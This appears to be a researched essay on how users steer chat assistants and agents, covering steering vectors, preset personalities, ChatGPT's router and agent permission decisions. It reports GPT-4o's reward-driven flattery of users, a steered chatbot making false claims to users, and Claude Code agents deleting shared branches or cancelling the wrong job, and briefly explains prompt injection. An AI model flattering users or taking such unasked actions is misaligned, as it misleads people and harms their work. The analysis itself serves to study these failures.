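Here x is the request, v is the list of scores and yₜ is the response's token at position t. The loss falls as the model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. Bad responses are also useful, because they show the model what a quality score of 2 looks like. Finally, the main model wrote new responses with quality set to 9, the scoring model graded them, and Dong and colleagues trained the main model again on the results. A user can then set humour to 9 and toxicity to 0.

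GPT-4 judged answers to 80 test questions and gave the largest SteerLM model 104 per cent of ChatGPT 3.5's total score. But the test kept quality and helpfulness at 9 and every other attribute at 0, so it measured how good the answers were, not whether the dial worked. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested scores. It describes a revised version that samples several responses and trains the model further towards those that match.

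A dial can also change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate copy of one model for each of several goals. For news summaries, one copy learned to be complete and another to be factually accurate. They then mixed the copies, parameter by parameter:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Each θᵢ stands for all the parameters of one copy, and the dial sets the shares λᵢ, which add up to 1. Rame and colleagues found that the averaged network produces sensible text when the copies start from the same pretrained model, and that it tends to score at least as well on each goal as the weighted average of the copies' scores. If one copy scores 10 for completeness and 4 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 10, an even mix should get at least 7 on both.

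Mixing the goals before training instead takes a separate training run for every position of the dial. With four goals and steps of 10 per cent, that means 286 runs, compared with four for mixing parameters. In tests with LLaMA-7b, a small language model, mixing parameters gave somewhat worse results than mixing the goals on one summarization task and marginally better results on another. A mixture runs as fast as a single model, but every setting produces a different model, which is awkward for a company that serves many people from one copy. The dial is also useful only for goals that people would trade against each other, and few readers would want to turn accuracy down.

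The last method is activation steering, which Chen and colleagues used in TalkTuner. The dial's position, d, sets how much of a direction v the system adds to the model's activations, h:

h ← h + d·v

To find v, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had a model answer questions with an instruction to show a trait and with an instruction to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations:

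v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

A negative d pushes the answers the other way. The method needs no retraining. It also acts on every token, whereas a written instruction can lose its effect over a long conversation. But it requires access to the model's internals, so an outside developer can't add such a dial to a closed model.

### When "shorter" isn't precise enough

Written instructions are poor at expressing degree. One participant in a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had asked a chatbot for a shorter text and complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%". Their paper, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, presents Malleable Prompting, a technique that turns phrases in a user's prompt into controls. In "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", the word "funny" can become a slider and the number 3 a counter.

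The slider exaggerates or weakens the effect that the phrase already has. At each step, the model calculates the probability of a possible next token x with the phrase in the prompt and again without it:

F(x) = log p(x | with phrase) − log p(x | without phrase)

new log p(x) = log p(x | without phrase) + λ·F(x)

The phrase has no effect when λ is 0 and its ordinary effect when λ is 1. Suppose "funny" ordinarily doubles the probability of the word "glitter" from 1 to 2 per cent. Setting λ to 3 multiplies the original probability by 2³ = 8, which gives 8 per cent before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Each slider requires extra computation because the model has to make additional predictions for it.

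To test how closely the output followed the slider, Zhang and colleagues generated texts at settings from 1 to 7 and had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each quality came through, also from 1 to 7. With a perfect dial, each step would raise the rating by one point. Malleable Prompting raised it by 0.61 points per step on average, compared with 0.32 when the prompt contained the number instead. The effect levelled off when λ reached about 3.3, so the finished slider stops at 3. GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, so the exact gains per step are uncertain.

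Twelve daily users of language models then tried to reproduce target texts with Malleable Prompting and with ordinary chat. They revised an email or an explanation through three versions, each with four requirements, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. On average, they met 3.61 of the four with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control 6.3 with the widgets and 4.1 without. The modest gain in accuracy is better evidence than the larger gain in sense of control, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people can feel in control of settings that do nothing. Even the gain in accuracy may not be due to the widgets alone, because the interface also suggested preferences, kept a history of versions and highlighted the words that each widget had affected.

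The study gave participants a target, which people writing for themselves have to find on their own. For a quality such as "professional", one participant had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before they could tell what the middle of the slider meant. Eight of the twelve participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

### Overshooting and side effects

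If the system pushes the activations too far, the text falls apart. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, looked for the usable range in five small open models. They measured how far an answer leaned towards a preference, E, by comparing it with restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They also measured perplexity, PPL, which rises when a language model finds a text improbable and served as a rough sign of damage. They then combined the two:

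(E at d − E at 0) / (PPL at d / PPL at 0)

This value drops when a stronger push damages the text faster than it changes the message. Three of the models tolerated values of d between −30 and 30, and the other two only between −10 and 10. A setting that is moderate for one model can therefore be too strong for another, so a company would have to recalibrate the dial whenever it replaced the model. Even with d at 0, the models favoured touristy places over hip ones, and suggestions for adults over those for children.

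Some qualities are also much easier to steer than others. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 style vectors in two small models and tuned the strength of each one. Bullet points, a formal tone and capital letters for emphasis worked well in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and if-then sentences were among the weakest. The researchers suggest that steering suits qualities that run through a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Many vectors tuned on short questions also had a weaker effect on summaries and emails, so a dial marked "second person" could work in a chat but do little in a summary.

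Users will often want to set more than one quality. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the traits came through 16 to 40 points weaker on a 100-point scale than when they applied each alone. Several ways of combining vectors made the text incoherent, and those that kept it coherent tended to let one trait dominate. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits.

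Part of the trouble is that directions overlap. Let v₁ and v₂ have length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Adding d·v₁ then also moves the activations by c·d along v₂. If v₁ stands for formality, v₂ for coldness and c is 0.5, turning formality up by 10 also turns coldness up by 5, although nobody has touched that dial. A developer can subtract the overlap from the second vector:

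v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁

The coldness dial then no longer changes formality, but the formality dial still makes the answers colder. Subbiah and colleagues tried this correction, and the traits still came through 16 points less strongly in one model and 29 in the other. Bo and colleagues had more success steering cuisine and age-appropriateness together, though they had picked the two preferences that overlapped least. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) urges caution about tying any high-level behaviour to a single direction.

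Better mathematics can't remove every side effect, because some qualities are linked. A funnier letter of complaint will probably be less professional. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sliders can't fully separate such qualities, and that the effect of "funny" depends on the rest of the prompt. A user can easily see this kind of side effect in the letter, but would find it much harder to notice the false claim about flights that TalkTuner's chatbot made to users it inferred were poor.

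Given these problems, activation steering needs to offer something that a written instruction doesn't. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of dial on 100 concepts, using a language model to judge how strongly each concept appeared and how good the answer was. They built a model trained from the start to receive control signals through a separate channel, and compared it with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size. Steering vectors in Pythia came close to the new model's strength of control only when the quality of the text had collapsed. Training Pythia on lists of scores, as in SteerLM, also gave weaker control than the new model. But when Pythia was trained on the same examples with the request written as an ordinary instruction, control was stronger than in the new model, although Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours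 this method. In two small but more capable models, a plain instruction with no special training was about as strong as the new control channel and gave better answers.

That need not contradict the poor result for written settings in Zhang and colleagues' test. Castillo and colleagues measured how strongly a concept could be expressed, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether its strength increased in even steps. An instruction may be enough for an on/off switch, but a slider needs something that responds to small changes.

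### A slider, a quiz and a guess

A dial's fidelity matters to users only if they or the system can find the right position. Bo and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment first released in 2025 and published in November 2026. They recruited 14 people in the United States and Canada and used gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, because it responded to both steering and prompts.

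Participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10 on four dimensions: budget or luxury, touristy or hip, Asian or American food, and suggestions for children or for adults. They then did four tasks, such as choosing a gift or planning a holiday, each with a different version of the chatbot that had no history to draw on. They chatted until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed.

One version had a slider from −100 to 100 that participants could move at any time. Another began with a short quiz where they compared two answers written at different settings. The system moved both settings towards the preferred answer and repeated this two or three times. A third version learned from the conversation, and the fourth had no steering, so participants could only type what they wanted.

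The table compares the results. Agreement is the share of participants whose dial ended up on the side they had said they preferred. Error is the average distance between the dial and their stated preference. Match is the correlation between stated preferences and what the chatbot expressed in its answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Version | Agreement | Error | Match of answers | Favourite of |
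|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 | 0.46 | 6 people |
| Quiz | 86% | 41.4 | 0.59 | 3 people |
| Learning from conversation | 57% | 50.1 | 0.26 | 5 people |
| Prompting alone | – | – | 0.11 | Nobody |

The slider has an unfair advantage in the first two columns. Participants had just rated how much they liked luxury on one scale, and they then answered nearly the same question with the slider. The slider's error therefore largely measures how consistently people answer the same question twice. Two of the 14 participants set the slider on the opposite side from their own rating.

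The match column is a fairer test because it concerns the answers people received, and the quiz did best on it. Yet the quiz's settings barely correlated (0.04) with what its answers expressed. Bo and colleagues attribute this to what people typed. The quiz placed one participant at 75 towards budget, although this person wanted luxury and kept asking for things like designer brands. Such requests pulled the answers back towards the person's real preference, so the quiz's match result partly reflects its users' corrections. With so few people, the difference between the quiz and the slider could also be due to chance.

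The learning version did little better than no learning at all. If participants' ratings had been evenly spread over the ten-point scale, a dial left at zero would have been off by about 56 on average, compared with 50.1 for this version. Its rule was very simple:

new d = old d + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

A small classifier estimated dissatisfaction from the tone of the latest message. The system chose which way to move the dial by checking whether the message was closer in meaning to phrases such as "I want more luxury" or "I want lower cost", and p converted the result to the dial's scale. Neutral messages counted partly as dissatisfaction, so even a question about opening hours could move the dial. A current language model that read the whole conversation would almost certainly do better. The experiment therefore shows only that a slider can beat this rule, not that it beats inference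 in general.

The comparison with prompting has a similar weakness. Bo and colleagues call their baseline relatively weak because it used a small model and gave people no help with writing a prompt. Even so, participants didn't rate any of the steered versions significantly higher than prompting for satisfaction, control or how likely they were to use it again, though they did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better. The slider's better accuracy didn't produce an obvious gain in satisfaction, but a study of 14 people could have missed a fairly large one.

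Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Bo and colleagues defined each person's favourite as the version they were most likely to use again, and nobody's favourite was prompting. Ignoring ties, the chance of that result would be only about 2 per cent if all four versions were equally appealing. People who liked the slider mostly valued being in charge. One person who preferred the learning version wanted the chatbot to "let me just dump my thoughts" and work out the rest, while another participant found the guess it displayed "judgy". A participant who liked the quiz compared it to an eye test. Several people wanted to correct what the learning version had inferred, so the best design for them might show the guess on a slider they could adjust.

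### A direction learned from corrections

The strongest recent case for inference uses the same steering formula but doesn't ask the user to set anything. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, start from the revisions people request after an answer, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". For each past conversation s, their system records the model's average activations during its first reply and during a later reply that took the user's feedback into account. It then averages the differences over all S conversations:

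v = (1/S)·Σₛ (h after feedback − h before feedback)

When the user asks something new, the system adds α·v to the activations, where α sets the strength. Suppose someone asks for the missing steps in a proof and later in a recipe. Averaging should largely cancel out the changes specific to mathematics or cooking and keep the changes that reflect the wish for more steps, so nobody has to name the preference.

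Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 four-round conversations with the assistant, which never saw the profile. The researchers then generated answers on ten new topics, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used the profile to judge which answers the user would prefer. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 for the assistant Qwen3-8B, and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Gaps of that size mean winning about 80 per cent of direct comparisons.

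It is less clear how much of this improvement came from personalization. Wang and colleagues also gave five of the users other users' directions. A user's own direction did better, but only by 32 to 72 points with the smaller model and 37 to 105 with the larger one. If these figures are comparable with the total gain of about 240 to 250 points, most of the improvement came from changes that suited the simulated users in general. A company could build those changes into its default without inferring anything about an individual.

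The users' tastes also came from a language model. The profiles listed biographical and professional facts but didn't say what kind of answers each person liked, so the simulated user and the judge both had to guess. *PersonaMem-v2* found that models judge preferences best when people fit the stereotype of their background, and simulated users probably fit it more closely than real ones do. Agreement between the two models about what an accountant wants therefore doesn't show that real accountants want it.

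Wang and colleagues compared UPSHIFT with no steering, so we don't know how it would compare with a dial that the user sets. A short written summary of the same feedback would be another important comparison, because plain instructions did so well in Castillo and colleagues' test. UPSHIFT also needs a history of corrections, whereas a slider works in the first conversation. And a single direction can't represent preferences that depend on the task, such as wanting long explanations of physics and short replies about travel. If a user regularly pushes the assistant to be more flattering or more confident than it should be, the averaged direction will push every answer the same way, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

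More steering wasn't always better. A separate test measured whether a model remembers a preference after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 78.4 per cent without steering to 83.6 per cent with α at 0.05, then fell to 83.4 per cent at 0.07. The best strength may differ between people, so an app could let users set α with a slider marked "adapt to me". Setting it to zero would restore the ordinary model. At any other setting, users would be strengthening an unlabelled blend of preferences, and could judge its effect only by reading the answers.

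## What have chat assistants let their users set, and with what result?

Companies that run chat assistants have tested settings on far more people than any of these experiments did, but they publish few results. In March 2023, Microsoft gave users of Bing Chat, which it later renamed Copilot, a choice of three styles. Microsoft said "Precise" gave shorter answers that stayed close to search results, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell in between.

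### Bing Chat's three styles

The labels on Bing Chat's styles described only part of what changed when a user switched between them. OnMSFT reported that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said the styles used differently trained models as well as different prompts. By August 2023, Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, while Balanced used a mix of GPT-4 and other models, according to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*. Users who wanted GPT-4 for every answer therefore had to choose Creative or Precise, even if they preferred Balanced's tone.

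Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reported Parakhin's November 2023 estimate that "maybe 60-70%" of people used Balanced, the default mode, and about 15 per cent used each of the other modes. So about three users in ten had moved off the default, compared with a few per cent for most recommender settings. Bing offered the choice at the start of a conversation, which probably explains much of the difference.

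The split is weak evidence of which tone people liked, because Balanced was also the default and the fastest option. Balanced sometimes used GPT-4 and its label didn't mention models, so MSPoweruser's *Majority of Copilot users prefer GPT-3.5's speed over GPT-4's performance, reveals Microsoft* goes too far in treating the split as a choice between two models. Parakhin took the split to mean that people value speed more than many realize.

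Microsoft removed Copilot's chat styles in mid-2024. When mornem (2024) asked about them in the forum thread *Copilot chat "Styles" missing*, a Microsoft employee replied that the company wanted a simpler experience and that people could still ask for a tone in their prompt. In another thread, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user passed on an explanation from Microsoft's support staff, who said that Copilot should pick the right model itself and spare people the "cognitive overhead". Microsoft thus replaced the styles with typed requests for tone and inference about which model to use.

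One person in that thread said that typing "precise" into the prompt worked as well as the old button. Another, who paid for Copilot, kept getting the creative style and could no longer set a default. A few forum posts can't show which experience was more common, but one would expect the second if typing a word changes the tone but not the model.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI's trouble with flattery in April 2025 came from inferring what users liked as a group and building that into the default model for everyone. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this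 and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w)·main + w·thumbs

and an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. With w at 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The balance tips at 0.4, and beyond that point training pushes the model towards flattery for everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

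The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

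The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers. More ratings would still have been biased towards agreeable answers.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised a choice of personalities and easier ways to adjust the assistant. These controls are a sensible response to differences in taste but an odd remedy for flattery. Users who disliked the compliments could already forbid them through custom instructions. The people most at risk took the flattery for an honest opinion, so they had no reason to look for a setting. OpenAI also decided to test for flattery before future launches, which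 does more to protect them.

### A router replaces the menu

Before August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are slower but usually better at hard questions. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, described in its *Introducing GPT-5*, that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router partly on records of when users switched models themselves, according to a passage quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*.

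Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, it had risen from 7 to 24 per cent. Based on these figures, Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

OpenAI's switch to a router is the clearest natural comparison so far between a choice users make and one a system infers for them. Within days, OpenAI moved most of the decision between a quick answer and a considered one from users to the router, while the product and its users stayed the same. Use of reasoning more than tripled among subscribers and rose at least sevenfold among free users.

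But OpenAI also released new models on the same day, and many people must have been trying them out of curiosity. Subscribers could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, by hand, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, so the 24 per cent includes people who chose it themselves. The notes mention a menu only for paying users, which makes the free users' figures the better test of the router. The Decoder (2025) reported on 8 August that OpenAI had fixed early problems with the router and that GPT-5 should "seem smarter from today".

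Altman's figures measure daily use, so they can make it look as if fewer people used the old menu than did. If every subscriber had used a reasoning model one day in fourteen, the daily share would still have been about 7 per cent. SemiAnalysis wrote that over 99 per cent of free users had never interacted with a reasoning model, but a daily share below 1 per cent would not establish that.

The figures also don't show that people got better answers. The router clearly gave more people access to reasoning, but it may have used reasoning on the wrong questions. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi thought the router helped people who hadn't known there was a menu, but called it "okay but not great".

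### Why users objected

The backlash made the headline of Goldman (2025), *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, which also suggested that routers might be the future of AI. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* lists several complaints. Some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning. Others suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive questions to cheaper models.

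Only some of these complaints were about inference. People who missed GPT-4o would have missed it just as much if OpenAI had replaced it with a menu of new models. The suspicion about costs is harder to dismiss, because reasoning uses more computing power and the company that guesses whether a question needs it also pays for it. A user who gets a quick reply can't tell whether the question was easy or a longer answer would have cost too much. SemiAnalysis expected routing to lower OpenAI's costs.

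On 12 August, OpenAI let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and restored GPT-4o for paying users. It said most people would want Auto. It later removed the router in two steps.

| From | Free users | Plus and Pro subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Router | Router, or Thinking by hand |
| 12 August 2025 | Router | Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Fast model unless they select Thinking | Auto still available |
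| 14 September 2026 | Fast model unless they select Think | The level they select |

ChatGPT users now decide how much reasoning they want, although ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons. OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that the new default for free users was also the fastest and cheapest model in its series. If free users behaved as they had before the router, most of them stopped getting answers that used reasoning. OpenAI announced both changes without usage figures, and the December one coincided with another new model.

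The Decoder would have preferred OpenAI to teach users that slower answers are often better, but OpenAI has tended to accommodate their impatience. In January 2026, it shortened two of the thinking settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Users may have wanted this, but the preference may also be like those inferred from activity logs in a feed, since someone who gives up waiting hasn't necessarily judged that the quick answer was good enough.

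### The same label, a different amount of thinking

With the January change, OpenAI also unintentionally reduced the "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until 4 February. For nearly four weeks, people who had asked for long reasoning got less of it than before under the same label, and most of them had no way to check.

OpenAI has changed this control at least seven times since GPT-5 came out. In June 2026 it renamed "Standard" to "Medium" and "Extended" to "High", and in August it gave subscribers a slider. Each change gives people who rarely adjust settings another reason not to use this one.

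Some inference remains, because the models now vary how long they think. From November 2025, OpenAI's Instant model reasoned a little on harder questions, and its Thinking model adjusted its time to the task. The user therefore sets a rough level and the system works out the details. This seems better than the original router, because users know whether they are in a hurry, while the model can probably estimate a question's difficulty better than they can. In October 2026, OpenAI also began letting ChatGPT choose the format of its answers, such as plain text, a diagram or a small calculator.

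Microsoft has kept more of the automatic choice. In December 2025 it gave workplace users of Copilot a menu with "Auto" as the default, alongside "Quick response" and "Think deeper", and Copilot remembers the choice from one chat to the next (Microsoft, 2025). According to the help page for the ordinary version, Think Deeper takes up to 10 seconds, which users can time for themselves. In autumn 2025 Microsoft also introduced "real talk", a conversation style that challenges the user's assumptions. It is the only feature resembling the old tones that has returned.

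### Personalities and goblins

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also released the personalities it had promised. Users could keep the default or pick Cynic, Robot, Listener or Nerd. Within a week, people were complaining that the default was too reserved, so OpenAI made it warmer, for instance by adding remarks like "Good question", less than four months after withdrawing an update that praised people too much. By November users could choose from seven alternatives to the default, including Friendly, Efficient and Candid, and in December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Users who disagree about warmth can now each set it themselves instead of waiting for OpenAI to change the default.

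Nerdy (formerly Nerd) is the only preset with a published share. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). This figure counts responses, not people, and excludes the other six alternatives, so total preset use could be several times higher.

That small share had surprisingly wide effects. Nerdy worked through a written instruction to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy", and OpenAI also trained its models to follow the style. Without anyone intending it, the reward for nerdiness favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy responses produced 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT. Compared with the rest of ChatGPT, the rate per response was

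(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as high. The habit then spread to people who had never chosen Nerdy. During training, goblins became more common without the Nerdy instruction in nearly the same proportion as with it, and some of the affected answers ended up in the training data for later models.

Goblins are harmless, but the same thing could happen with a more serious trait. If a company rewards a model for being agreeable whenever a user picks a friendly personality, the model may also become more agreeable with users who didn't pick it. Developers who add a preset through training should therefore also test the default. A preset that consists only of an instruction carries less of this risk.

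OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Nerdy personality in March 2026 and moved its users to the default personality. They could write their own version in custom instructions. Since November 2025, edits to custom instructions have applied to existing conversations as well as new ones, and in July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. It has not said how many people use custom instructions.

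In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70 per cent of people using ChatGPT's health features let it use their connected data without asking each time. It then dropped the separate health default, so new connections follow a user's general permissions, which normally allow such use without asking. People who connect their medical records are presumably more trusting than most, but in this case OpenAI did let users' choices guide the default.

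### What users may change

A setting for warmth shouldn't let a user turn off honesty, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on such limits. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's firmest rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the models, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last. They are defaults that a user can override implicitly, and they cover most choices of tone and length.

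Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behaviour, companies that build on Claude can adjust it within those limits, and users can adjust it within what those companies allow. For example, users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of danger. Claude is meant to be more cautious about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to be more careful.

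That asymmetry is reasonable, since wrongly granting a request for more caution usually does less harm than wrongly granting a request for less. But the line between style and substance isn't always clear. Softening bad news about a business plan changes only the tone if the user still understands that the news is bad, but it changes the substance if they don't. OpenAI draws a similar line between warmth and flattery, and calls teaching a model the difference "an ongoing research challenge".

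### Couldn't people just ask?

In *The "Meta" Interface*, Laraki says she thinks settings pages already feel like "legacy UI". When ChatGPT began ending its answers with teasers, such as an offer to tell her a "next-level move", she told it to stop. She argues that people can now say what they want in their own words, at the moment it matters, without learning what the company calls the feature or where to find the setting.

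She is largely right about the style of a single answer. Plain instructions did as well as purpose-built controls in the tests by Castillo and colleagues, and Microsoft relied on the same argument when it dropped Bing's tones. Since then, the main control to return to Copilot has been a choice of how long it thinks. Fine adjustments are harder to put into words. For example, the person who asked for half the length got a fifth.

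Laraki may have to repeat a typed request in the next conversation unless ChatGPT stores it, and it is hard to predict what ChatGPT will store. Custom instructions solve this by saving up to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words, of the user's own text. Users still make requests in their own words, as Laraki does, but they enter them on the settings page she wants to leave behind.

A request also helps only the user who makes it. Laraki noticed the teasers, saw that they were a trick to prolong the conversation, and realized she could object. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI reduced this kind of phrasing in its Instant model, which helped everyone who had been irritated by the teasers but said nothing, and those who had kept clicking. A better default during the flattery episode likewise reached people whom neither a setting nor a conversation would have helped.

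Some limits have to hold whatever anyone types. Parents can switch off ChatGPT's memory or image generation for a teenager, which would be pointless if the teenager could talk the assistant out of it. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI opened to all logged-in users in June 2026, restricts access to the web and outside services. This reduces the risk from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the assistant reads. If a user types "never send my files to anyone", the model might still follow an attacker's hidden instruction to send them. If the connection is switched off, the model can't send the files through it, even if it follows the attacker's instruction.

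## What should an AI agent be told, and what should it work out or ask?

If a chat assistant misjudges how long an answer should be, its user loses a few seconds. An agent can email the wrong person, delete the wrong files or buy the wrong ticket, and its user may be unable to undo it. Suppose an agent guesses right 95 times in 100, each right guess is worth €1 to its user, and each wrong one costs €20. After 100 guesses, the user has gained €95 and lost €100, even though the same accuracy would be excellent for a recommendation feed.

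Even a direct instruction can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents involving Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In both cases, a short question would have clarified what the user meant.

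### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out when a system should act, ask or leave the user alone. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated. The test case was LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule an appointment. It could then fill in the calendar, ask first or do nothing.

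Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and u the value to the user of each possible outcome. The expected values of the three options are:

EU(act) = p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted)

EU(ask) = p·u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(ask, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p·u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(nothing, unwanted)

LookOut picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if they don't, asking first subtracts 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average. Asking is worth p − 0.2, because LookOut then opens the calendar only if the user says yes. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 20 per cent, ask if it is between 20 and 80 per cent, and act if it is higher.

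An agent often knows that its user wants something but not exactly what. Suppose someone has asked for a train ticket and the agent has to guess which train. The right ticket is worth 1, and a wrong one costs c. Asking always produces the right ticket, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If p is now the probability that the agent's guess is right, acting unasked is worth p − (1 − p)c. The agent should therefore act unasked only if

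p > 1 − 0.2/(1 + c)

The agent has to be more than 90 per cent sure before buying without asking if a wrong ticket costs 1, and more than 99 per cent sure if it costs 20. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should therefore buy a ticket that is cheap to change but ask before buying an expensive one that the user can't return.

An agent can also make its errors less harmful. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An agent can similarly write an email without sending it, or put a coat in the basket without paying.

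A standing rule, such as "never book a train before eight", saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly. If the rule takes 2 units of effort to set and covers 50 decisions, it takes 0.04 units per decision, a fifth of the effort of asking. It saves effort once it has covered more than ten decisions. Where the rule applies, the agent would have to be more than 98 per cent sure to do better by guessing, even if an error were only as bad as 1 unit of effort.

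The trouble is that a rule can be too blunt. The same person might gladly take the 7.30 train to get to a funeral. If the rule gives the wrong result in a share q of cases, it is worth

1 − 0.04 − q(1 + c)

per decision. This still beats asking every time if q is below 8 per cent when an error costs 1, but q has to be below about 0.8 per cent when an error costs 20. For expensive decisions, then, the rule should usually trigger a question instead of settling the matter. A spending limit can work this way, with the agent buying freely below the limit and asking above it.

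LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say whether their threshold for buying a coat is 97 or 99 per cent. A rule such as "Ask me before you spend more than €50" is much easier to choose, and it makes the agent ask when a mistake would start to matter.

### How well can a system predict permission?

Phone apps raised this problem before agents did, because they request location, messages and other personal data too often for anyone to approve each request. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days and logged a sensitive request about every six seconds. Once a day, they used a prompt on the phone to ask each participant whether they would have allowed a recent request, and participants said they would have refused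 60 per cent of the requests they were shown.

By then, Android had begun asking users the first time an app wanted a type of data and applying their answer to later requests. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that this method would have matched participants' later answers about 84 per cent of the time. People's answers can depend on the circumstances. Someone might let an app use their location while they look at a map, but not when the app is running in the background. A model that took account of such circumstances, and learned from other people as well as from 12 of the user's own answers, was right 96.8 per cent of the time.

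That figure is a median, and the model was least reliable for the people who most wanted case-by-case decisions. Fifty-three per cent of participants allowed or refused nearly everything, which made them easy to predict. The others varied their answers with the situation. For them, asking once gave the right answer only 64 per cent of the time. The model reduced those errors by 43 per cent, for an accuracy of about 80 per cent.

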